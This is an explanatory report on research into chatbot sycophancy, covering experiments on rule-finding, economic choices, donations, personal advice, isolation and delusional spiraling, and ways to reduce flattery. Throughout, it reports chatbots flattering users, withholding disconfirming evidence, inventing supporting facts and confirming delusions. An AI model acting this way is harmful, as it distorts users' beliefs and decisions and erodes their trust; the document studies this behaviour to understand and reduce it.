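| Confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Praise the player's thinking | 11.8% | Not given |
| Contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
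| Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the player's guesses, perhaps because it treated a guess as a request for more examples of the same kind. Players who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often. They also became much less confident, perhaps because most of them still hadn't found the rule and could tell that their guesses had failed.

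Players whose chatbot praised them succeeded more often than those with the ordinary chatbot. The difference could well be due to chance, but it is no evidence that compliments were the problem.

Batista and Griffiths also prove mathematically that a perfectly rational player can be misled this way if they don't expect the chatbot to choose examples that suit their guess. In an illustration with invented counts, a player thinks two rules are equally likely. Ten sequences fit the narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", and a hundred, including those ten, fit the broad rule, "even numbers". The player names the narrow rule, and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12.

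If the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, the chance of getting 8-10-12 would be 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one. The player therefore considers the narrow rule ten times as likely as the broad one, and raises its probability from 50% to 91%. A second example like this raises it to 99%. But the examples aren't evidence for either rule, because the player had named the narrow one and the chatbot would have given examples that fit it whichever rule was true.

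Across many such players, the average belief doesn't move. Say half of them name the narrow rule. They all see a sequence that goes up by two and become 91% sure of that rule. The other half name the broad rule and see a random even sequence. One in ten of them happens to see a sequence that goes up by two and also becomes 91% sure of the narrow rule, while the rest see a sequence that rules it out. The average probability that players give to the narrow rule is still 50%, though each player is now much surer of one rule or the other.

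The experiment doesn't show that people would have done better without a chatbot, because nobody worked on the puzzle alone. In Wason's original version, players proposed their own sequences and tended to choose ones that fitted their guess, so they could mislead themselves without a chatbot. About 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. This uneven dropout makes the comparison of confidence less reliable, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 60 points.

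### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether flattery changes what people choose, often with real money at stake. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of thirty tasks. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and shares, deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, and saying how far they supported a government policy.

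For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of their tasks, they then decided straight away. In the others, they talked with either the ordinary chatbot or the more sycophantic one for up to four minutes before deciding.

Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though it mostly gave arguments for the side the user already favoured. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence was at least marginally significant in only ten. In one task, deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee, similarly weak evidence suggested that the gap widened, but one such result in 30 could easily be due to chance.

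The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because three of the tasks had only two possible answers, such as voting or not voting. If nearly everyone who leans towards voting does vote, anything that adds a little randomness to their decisions will narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced the choices in those three tasks with participants' ratings of how likely each answer was to be right, the overall narrowing was 0.13 standard deviations.

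One of the tasks shows how a flattering chatbot can still improve a decision. A company's earnings rose from $50,000 to $75,000, and participants had to forecast the next year's figure. They knew that the next increase would be 20% of the previous increase plus 80% of a market trend of $5,000. The increase is therefore $5,000 plus $4,000, so the correct forecast is $84,000. Someone leaning towards a high forecast might expect another jump of $25,000, to $100,000. A chatbot can tell this person that their optimism is well founded and still calculate the correct forecast for them.

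Participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, on the seven tasks with a correct answer. Choices also tended to converge more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts or mentioned a number close to the right answer. Longer conversations didn't produce more convergence, so the benefit doesn't seem to have come simply from more time to think.

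Participants also became more confident in their final choice, though that choice had often moved away from their first leaning. Growing confidence could be a worrying sign after what happened to the chief executives, but the ordinary chatbot didn't make people significantly surer that the right answer lay on the side they had originally favoured. They had some reason to be more confident on the tasks with correct answers, but there is no way to tell whether the extra confidence was deserved on questions of taste or fairness.

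The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the convergence. People who used it ended up about as far apart as people who used no chatbot, and the difference of 0.03 standard deviations could easily be chance. The extra flattery therefore seems to have cancelled the benefit of the advice without making people more extreme than they would have been alone. This depended partly on the model, since the older GPT-4o still brought choices closer together when given the same sycophantic instructions, while GPT-5.2 did not.

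As in the political experiments, compliments seemed to matter less than content. The share of arguments that supported the user's side was the best predictor of how much choices converged, and the amount of flattering language was the worst.

These results would have surprised most specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. Most of the researchers (82.3%) predicted that the chatbot would push choices further apart, and only 10.0% predicted a convergence as large as the one that occurred. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have led some of them to overestimate its effect.

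### Advice on a donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared an AI adviser with a live human one. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The experiment involved 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or one of these advisers, or decided without advice.

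People found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation on each measure. They also found it more sycophantic, and the transcripts support this. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Almost no advisers, AI or human, openly challenged the plan.

This is a fairer comparison than one based on Reddit, whose users Maier and colleagues describe as argumentative. Still, the human advisers were strangers paid to take part in research, and they didn't put in much effort, writing about 65 words per conversation while the AI wrote 525.

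None of this made a clear difference to the donations.

| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of AI advice. The figures are consistent with a true reduction of as much as £10. A large effect of either kind of adviser seems unlikely, though, because most people who received advice ended up close to the amount they first had in mind.

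The AI adapted its recommendations to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the teams compared the chatbot with different things. The table covers only comparisons with people who received no advice on the subject.

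| Study | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot told to be more sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | No significant increase in how extreme attitudes were | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Opposing choices 0.22 standard deviations closer | No significant change in the gap |
| Maier and colleagues | No significant change in donations | Not tested |

In the two studies that measured it, an ordinary chatbot didn't clearly push people further in the direction they already leaned. Cheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because they compared an approving chatbot with a critical one. A person might be as sure they were right after talking to a chatbot as after talking to nobody, but surer than after talking to a critic. Which comparison matters depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If they would have asked a blunt friend, the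 critical chatbot is the better comparison.

The teams also measured different things. People risk nothing by telling a researcher that they were right, whereas a bad forecast can lose them a bonus. They may therefore enjoy agreement more freely when they are only giving an opinion. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants' written messages to the other person in a quarrel also changed, and a message is closer to behaviour than a rating is. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence in tasks without payment as well, though they had only a few.

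Perhaps the biggest difference is how much information the chatbot had. In the economic tasks, the opening message described the whole problem, so the chatbot could point out something the user had missed. In a quarrel, it gets only the user's side. If someone says that their sister overreacted, the chatbot can't know what the sister would say, and agreeing makes the user less likely to wonder about it. Similarly, in the rule-finding game, the ordinary chatbot tended to withhold the sequences that would have exposed a wrong guess.

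Business decisions can resemble either case. An executive who pastes in a full set of accounts and asks for a forecast is in much the same position as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. One who describes a dispute with the head of a division, or a strategy whose main problem nobody has reported, is closer to the person complaining about their sister.

### Subtracting the expected flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think that discounting of expected flattery partly explains the convergence. Their mathematical model also shows when discounting can fail.

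Suppose a homeowner hopes that a new kitchen will be cheap and guesses that it will cost $20,000. Such guesses are typically off by $5,000. A chatbot's honest estimate would be $30,000, and such estimates are typically off by $4,000. But the chatbot shades its answer towards what the homeowner hopes to hear, taking off $4,000 on average, though the amount varies by about $3,000 from one answer to the next.

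Here the chatbot takes off exactly $4,000 and reports $26,000. The homeowner knows about the habit, so she adds $4,000 back and gets $30,000. This corrected figure could still be wrong, either because of the chatbot's own error or because it took off more or less than usual. Together these give the figure a typical error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 thousand dollars. That makes it as reliable as her own guess, so she settles on $25,000, halfway between the two.

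The table shows what happens in other cases if she always settles halfway between her first guess of $20,000 and the corrected figure.

| Chatbot's honest estimate | Shading | Figure it reports | Shading she expects | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 | $4,000 | $25,000 |
| $30,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 | None | $23,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
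| $30,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | None | $18,000 |

The advice moves her in the wrong direction only when the unexpected shading is larger than the gap between her first guess and the chatbot's honest estimate. In the fourth row, the unexpected shading is $12,000 and the gap is $10,000, so her final estimate is lower than her first guess.

In the last row, her first guess already matched the chatbot's honest estimate, so a modest amount of unexpected flattery was enough to make it worse. People who already know a subject well have less to gain from a chatbot's information, so its flattery may harm them more easily.

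Even if she knows the average amount of flattery, she can still be overconfident. Suppose she believes the chatbot always takes off exactly $4,000. She will then trust the corrected figure more than her own guess, giving it a weight of 61%. She will expect her final estimate to be off by about $3,100, but its typical error is about $3,600.

There is some evidence that people correct for chatbots' flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as they would if experience had taught them how much chatbots flatter. But regular users may also be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot, or more willing to trust it. And participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased. People probably can't correct for a slant they don't believe is there, unless they do it without realising.

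In the rule-finding game, a player who suspects that the chatbot is being agreeable can't correct for this by subtraction, because they can't work out from 8-10-12 what a random sequence would have been. The best they can do is ignore the example or ask for a sequence that would prove them wrong. In the donation experiment, the model's average suggestion in conversation differed by about £60 from its answer when asked directly. Probably nobody would have allowed for that much, and it is debatable whether they should have, since there is no correct amount to give to charity.

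### Holding on to a failing plan

None of the experiments on chatbots tested whether flattery makes people stick with a plan after poor results, as it seemed to do with chief executives. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made one decision about each problem and then moved on. Nobody in the political or personal conversations had to decide whether to keep their opinion after seeing its consequences.

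The rule-finding game comes closest, because players worked on the same problem for three rounds. Their confidence fell sharply when the sequences contradicted their guesses, so they didn't simply ignore bad results. But the median player spent only about five minutes on the task, and was probably less attached to a guess than an executive is to a strategy. Also, none of the game's chatbots was told to both praise players and contradict them, which would have been closer to what flattered executives experienced.

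A closer test would ask people to run a simulated company over many rounds. Partway through, the market would change so that their original strategy lost money. Everyone would see the same sales figures, but some would discuss them with a flattering chatbot, some with an even-handed one, and some with nobody. The researchers could count how many losing rounds each person played before changing strategy.

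## Whether ordinary users become isolated

An isolated chief executive consults few people who disagree, sees little evidence against the current plan and puts too much trust in flatterers. For the research on executives to apply to ordinary users, chatbots would have to create similar conditions for them, even though they still have bosses and friends who contradict them and bills to pay. In the longest experiment, people who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks became slightly more inclined to ask it, rather than a friend, for advice, but they spent as much time with other people as before. In a count of 1.5 million conversations, some, but fewer than one in a thousand, could have seriously distorted the user's beliefs.

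### Asking a chatbot instead of a friend

Unlike an executive's subordinates, an ordinary user's friends will often still object to a bad plan if asked, but the user may stop asking them.

Many young people now take personal matters to chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* cites surveys in which 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults used chatbots for personal support. Cheng and colleagues cite another survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations". But some of those teenagers might not have talked to anyone otherwise.

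Conversation records have the same limitation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed a million conversations with the company's chatbot and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Of the people in this group, 22% mentioned that they had also sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The others may have done so without mentioning it. Some people told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so for them the chatbot wasn't replacing one. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell whom people would otherwise have asked.

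Experiments can get closer to an answer. In the study that cites the surveys of teenagers, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user's plan might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because validating such plans could do the most harm.

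By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people. The effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties.

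A shorter experiment in the same paper suggests how a chatbot might displace a friend. After discussing a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, 592 people imagined raising it with someone they would normally ask. Those who used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both differences were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations). Still, someone who feels they have talked about a plan enough may not mention it to a friend who would have objected.

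The sycophantic chatbot doesn't seem to have turned people against each other. In a further experiment with 1,099 participants, it didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, compared with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, so this result suggests that some of the effect they found may have come from their critical chatbot.

Even ordinary chatbots may make people less comfortable asking others for advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. People became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts if their chatbot knew nothing about them or if it remembered earlier conversations. This didn't happen when the chatbot had a profile of the user from a questionnaire. The researchers suggest that this version seemed more like a machine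 and so less like a substitute for a person. However, everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we don't know whether comfort would have fallen without one.

Studies have linked using chatbots for companionship to less contact with other people, but it is hard to tell which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and followed up about a year later, when only 37% replied. Sustained companionship use predicted less human interaction, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for the low reply rate, but people who are losing touch with friends may also be the ones who keep using a companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study by Fang and colleagues, without a control group, in which people who talked to a chatbot for longer socialised less.

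### How a rational user can spiral into a false belief

Ordinary users often get clearer feedback than a chief executive does. For example, an overdrawn account shows that a budget has failed. But users don't get such definite feedback on whether their partner is being unfair or whether their new theory of physics is correct.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a chatbot could mislead even a perfect reasoner about such a question. The simulated user is deciding between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps.

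1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
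4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of one view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She will be more than 99% sure of the false view once she has heard twelve more reports for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reached 99% within 100 rounds.

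If an early report happens to be misleading, a user becomes more likely to state the false view, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it without trying to convince her of anything. The same process can also quickly make her more confident of the truth.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. An impartial chatbot almost never caused a catastrophic spiral. Making just 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate significantly, and when every reply was sycophantic, half the users became convinced of the false view. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* says the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", but even at that level the other half weren't misled.

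The first remedy they tested was to make the chatbot tell the truth, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. Suppose it always reports a fact that supports the user's view if it has one. If she states the false view, it can do this unless both facts point to the truth, so it reports a misleading fact 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. If she states the true view, it reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time.

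These average out to 40% misleading reports when she is undecided, the same as from an impartial chatbot, and 59% when she is 90% sure of the false view. Once she is more than about 71% sure of it, the conversation tends to make her surer. If the conversation went on indefinitely, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the false view, compared with under 1% for an impartial chatbot. Truthfulness helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem.

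The second remedy was to warn the user. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimated from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped relying on the chatbot.

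Even with the remedies combined, a truthful chatbot and a warned user, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The warned user was more vulnerable to a truthful chatbot than to one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. The remaining increase was sometimes small, but Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

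The model also gives the user no other source of evidence, so it assumes isolation and can't show that chatbots cause it. A simple extension shows how much this matters. Suppose that after each report from the truthful but always sycophantic chatbot, the user also comes across facts from elsewhere, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and gives them the same weight.

| Outside facts per round | How sure of the false view she must be before the conversation tends to make her surer |
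|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| One | 92% |
| Two | Never happens |

One outside fact per round makes a spiral much less likely to start, and two are enough to move her back towards the truth on average, however sure she has become. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which uses a different mathematical model of the same problem, also finds that strong outside evidence can reverse a false belief.

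Most ordinary users get plenty of outside evidence about their jobs and money, as did the flattered executives in the 2011 study, who still heard bad news. That evidence doesn't protect users who ask the chatbot to explain away each awkward fact, or who hold a belief that nothing in daily life tests.

Some people develop dangerous delusions during long chatbot conversations. Chandra and colleagues report that one organisation had documented almost 300 cases. In records from affected users, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that users and chatbots influenced each other. These researchers studied people whose chatbot use had already gone badly wrong, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

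### How often this happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how common these problems are. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see what happened to the user afterwards.

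| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

"Severe" here meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or invented information. Moderate cases, such as validating a questionable belief, were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

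Sycophantic validation was the most common way a conversation could distort beliefs, and outright invention was rare. The most frequent subject was what somebody else was thinking, which a chatbot can't know and the user may never check. Users typically asked for validation, built on it, and seldom tested the belief against reality. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. This resembles the loop in Chandra and colleagues' model, though users drove it more actively than the simulated user did.

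Some users seemed isolated. Among 3,850 conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, the researchers often found people dismissing other sources of help, such as a relative who "wouldn't be helpful". Most of these users still had at least partial support from other people. In a substantial minority of cases, support had collapsed or the conversation didn't reveal whether the user had any.

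The rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one severe case. More likely, a small number of people have many such conversations and most people have none. The counts of actual harm probably miss some cases, because a user who later regrets following the advice may never tell the chatbot. But the researchers used an AI classifier, and when a problem is this rare, even occasional false alarms could inflate the count.

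Moderate and severe cases became more common in conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because different users were giving ratings, or because people had come to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Trusting the chatbot more

Praise from many colleagues can look like a consensus to a chief executive. One chatbot's praise can't, but a user who takes the same plan to two more chatbots may think they have three independent opinions, even though the models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared all leaned towards the user.

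Trust can also grow with use. Participants in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time, and felt closer to it. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Some of this trust may be deserved, since people have reason to return to a source of good advice.

Sycophancy seems to make people feel understood more than it makes them feel right. In the three-week experiment, people who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points out of 7. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13. But the sycophantic chatbot's users were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. In contrast, flattered executives and people in the experiments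 on political conversations came to think more highly of themselves. This may be because talking about your own problems is less flattering than being told you are right about a political issue such as gun control.

Noticing flattery doesn't always reduce trust. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed it became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

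### Asking for criticism

A user worried about flattery can ask the chatbot to argue against them. Groups have long tried something similar by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, whatever that person really thinks. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on this by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that appeared to come from other members of their group. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher award. Participants were told either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so only the member's apparent sincerity differed.

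*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In a new experiment, the researchers varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion and measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. Sincere dissent produced better results than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

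Devil's advocates can still be better than no disagreement. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk report that past research found devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry more effective than methods without conflict, such as relying on an expert's recommendation. In dialectical inquiry, a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. Nemeth's results don't contradict this, because she compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed.

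If chatbots work the same way, one told to disagree should help more than one that only agrees, but less than a friend who thinks the plan is a mistake. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth says sincere dissent works because somebody really believes something different, and that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". Someone who has just told a chatbot to object can easily dismiss its objections as what they asked for.

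However, a chatbot may be better than a person at playing devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often struggle to argue convincingly for things they don't believe. It also describes an earlier study in which an AI devil's advocate got groups to examine information more carefully and, under the right conditions, improved their decisions. These groups were predicting risks, a task with checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to someone deciding alone whether to leave their job.

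The closest substitute Nemeth offers for a real dissenter takes much more effort. She describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where someone spends several days writing a memo on why a decision the firm has already made is wrong, then defends the memo under questioning. A chatbot could write the memo in seconds, but the user would then skip most of the thinking that Nemeth believes makes the exercise useful.

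Instructions can make chatbots less sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn test of sycophancy, tried a prompt that told models to hold their position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions while staying warm.

| Model | Sycophancy without the prompt | Sycophancy with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
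| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A stricter, purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points. But models using it failed to give appropriate validation in 8 to 42% of cases, for instance by not acknowledging something painful the user disclosed. The researchers adjusted the warmer prompt until it did well on their own test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

Users may find it simpler to keep their opinion to themselves. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. On GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the statements produced more, especially the confident ones. Turning a statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling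 the model not to be sycophantic.

Part of this result is almost true by definition, because a model can't agree with an opinion it hasn't been given. The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate or led to better decisions. And users can't easily hide their opinion about a quarrel, since their account of what happened usually reveals it.

Follow-up questions don't always help. In tests on romantic advice, *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that they could make a model validate the user less but agree more with the user's moral stance. A user might notice that the compliments had stopped and think the advice had become more balanced.

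The chatbot may also back down when users disagree with it. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back on Claude, compared with 9% of the others. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations in which users push back. In relationship conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Changes like this also help users who would never think to ask for criticism.

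Many people don't want criticism even when it is easy to get. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice had given the most useful advice.

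## Whether powerful users are harmed more

A chatbot that flattered a clerk and a chief executive equally could still do more damage by advising the chief executive, because power might make people easier to mislead or because powerful people's mistakes might do more harm. There is little evidence that powerful people are easier to mislead, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Their mistakes can certainly do more harm, but lawyers, boards and courts can catch some of them.

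### Power and advice taking

Psychologists measure advice taking by asking people to estimate something, showing them another person's estimate, and then asking again. The weight someone gives to advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 60 and settles on 90 has moved 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 25%.

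People with more power tend to give advice less weight. Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll reported four studies of this in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011). In one, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and coworkers rated how readily they took advice. Coworkers rated the professionals who reported more power as less ready to take advice. The same pattern appeared in estimation tasks, including two experiments in which the researchers varied participants' power. This seemed to be partly because power made people more confident in their first answer. In the last experiment, participants with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

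Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick found in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012) that participants who felt little or moderate power gave experts' advice more weight than novices', but those who felt powerful discounted both. Confidence and a feeling of competition with the adviser helped to explain this. When the researchers made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisers, those participants gave experts more weight than novices. Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct, which she has denied, in four other papers, so the similar findings by See and colleagues are useful support.

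Ignoring advice could protect a powerful person from a flattering adviser. Suppose a clerk and an executive both expect a product to sell 100,000 units, but it will sell 60,000. The clerk gives advice a weight of 50% and the executive gives it 20%.

| What the adviser says | Clerk's final estimate | Executive's final estimate | Who ends up closer to 60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (honest) | 80,000 | 92,000 | Clerk |
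| 80,000 (shaded towards the user's view) | 90,000 | 96,000 | Clerk |
| 100,000 (repeats the user's view) | 100,000 | 100,000 | Neither |
| 120,000 (exaggerates the user's view) | 110,000 | 104,000 | Executive |

The executive's stubbornness helps only if the adviser favors the executive's first leaning more strongly than the executive does. An ordinary chatbot doesn't seem to do this very often, since the one Conlon and Schwardmann tested moved people away from their first leaning on average. An executive who ignores such a chatbot mostly loses useful information.

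When the adviser repeats the user's estimate, the weight on advice can't be calculated because there is no gap between the two estimates. These experiments therefore can't show how people respond to pure agreement, which could still make an executive more confident in the estimate. If confidence is what makes powerful people ignore advice, an executive who has just heard a chatbot agree may pay less attention to the finance director an hour later. Power would then make people harder to persuade without making them harder to encourage, but nobody appears to have tested this.

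Executives may also feel less competitive towards a chatbot than towards a human adviser, because it isn't after their jobs, and so may listen to it more. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) cites studies in which AI advice had a weight of 25% to 30% in managers' final decisions. At that weight, a chatbot can affect a decision but usually doesn't settle it.

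### How much executives use AI

A chatbot can mislead executives only if they use it, and many use AI little or not at all. Fortune (2026) describes a study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research of about 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About two-thirds said they used AI, but only for around an hour and a half a week. A quarter didn't use it at work at all. Nearly 90% of the firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the past three years.

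This suggests lighter use than the Deloitte survey, in which 60% of executives said they regularly used AI to support their decisions, although an hour and a half a week could still be regular use. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so if Amar Bhidé is right that many executives exaggerate to seem forward-thinking, the true figures are lower.

Time spent with a chatbot is also a poor guide to how much it influences someone's decisions. An executive might spend an hour asking it to tidy up emails, and then five minutes asking whether to fire somebody.

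### Three hundred managers and one share price

One experiment has tested how ChatGPT affects the judgement of managers and executives. In *Research* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders had about 300 of them forecast the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. Participants saw a chart of the recent price, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, 2025). The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

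| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to other managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Accuracy of the second forecast | Worse than the first | Better than the first |
| Use of very exact forecasts, with decimals | More common | Less common |

The researchers treated very exact forecasts as a sign of overconfidence. They suggest that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed the managers and projected the past rise into the future. People in the groups heard other opinions and didn't want to look naive by being too enthusiastic.

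This result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can replace a conversation with colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about flattery. A flattering chatbot would encourage managers who expected a rise to expect a bigger one, and managers who expected a fall to expect a bigger fall. A chatbot that was simply optimistic about Nvidia would raise everyone's forecast. Both could raise the average forecast by the same amount. If four in five managers expected a rise, flattery that moved everyone by $8.52 in their own direction would also raise the average by $5.11. Comparing managers who were initially hopeful with those who were initially gloomy would help show which explanation was right.

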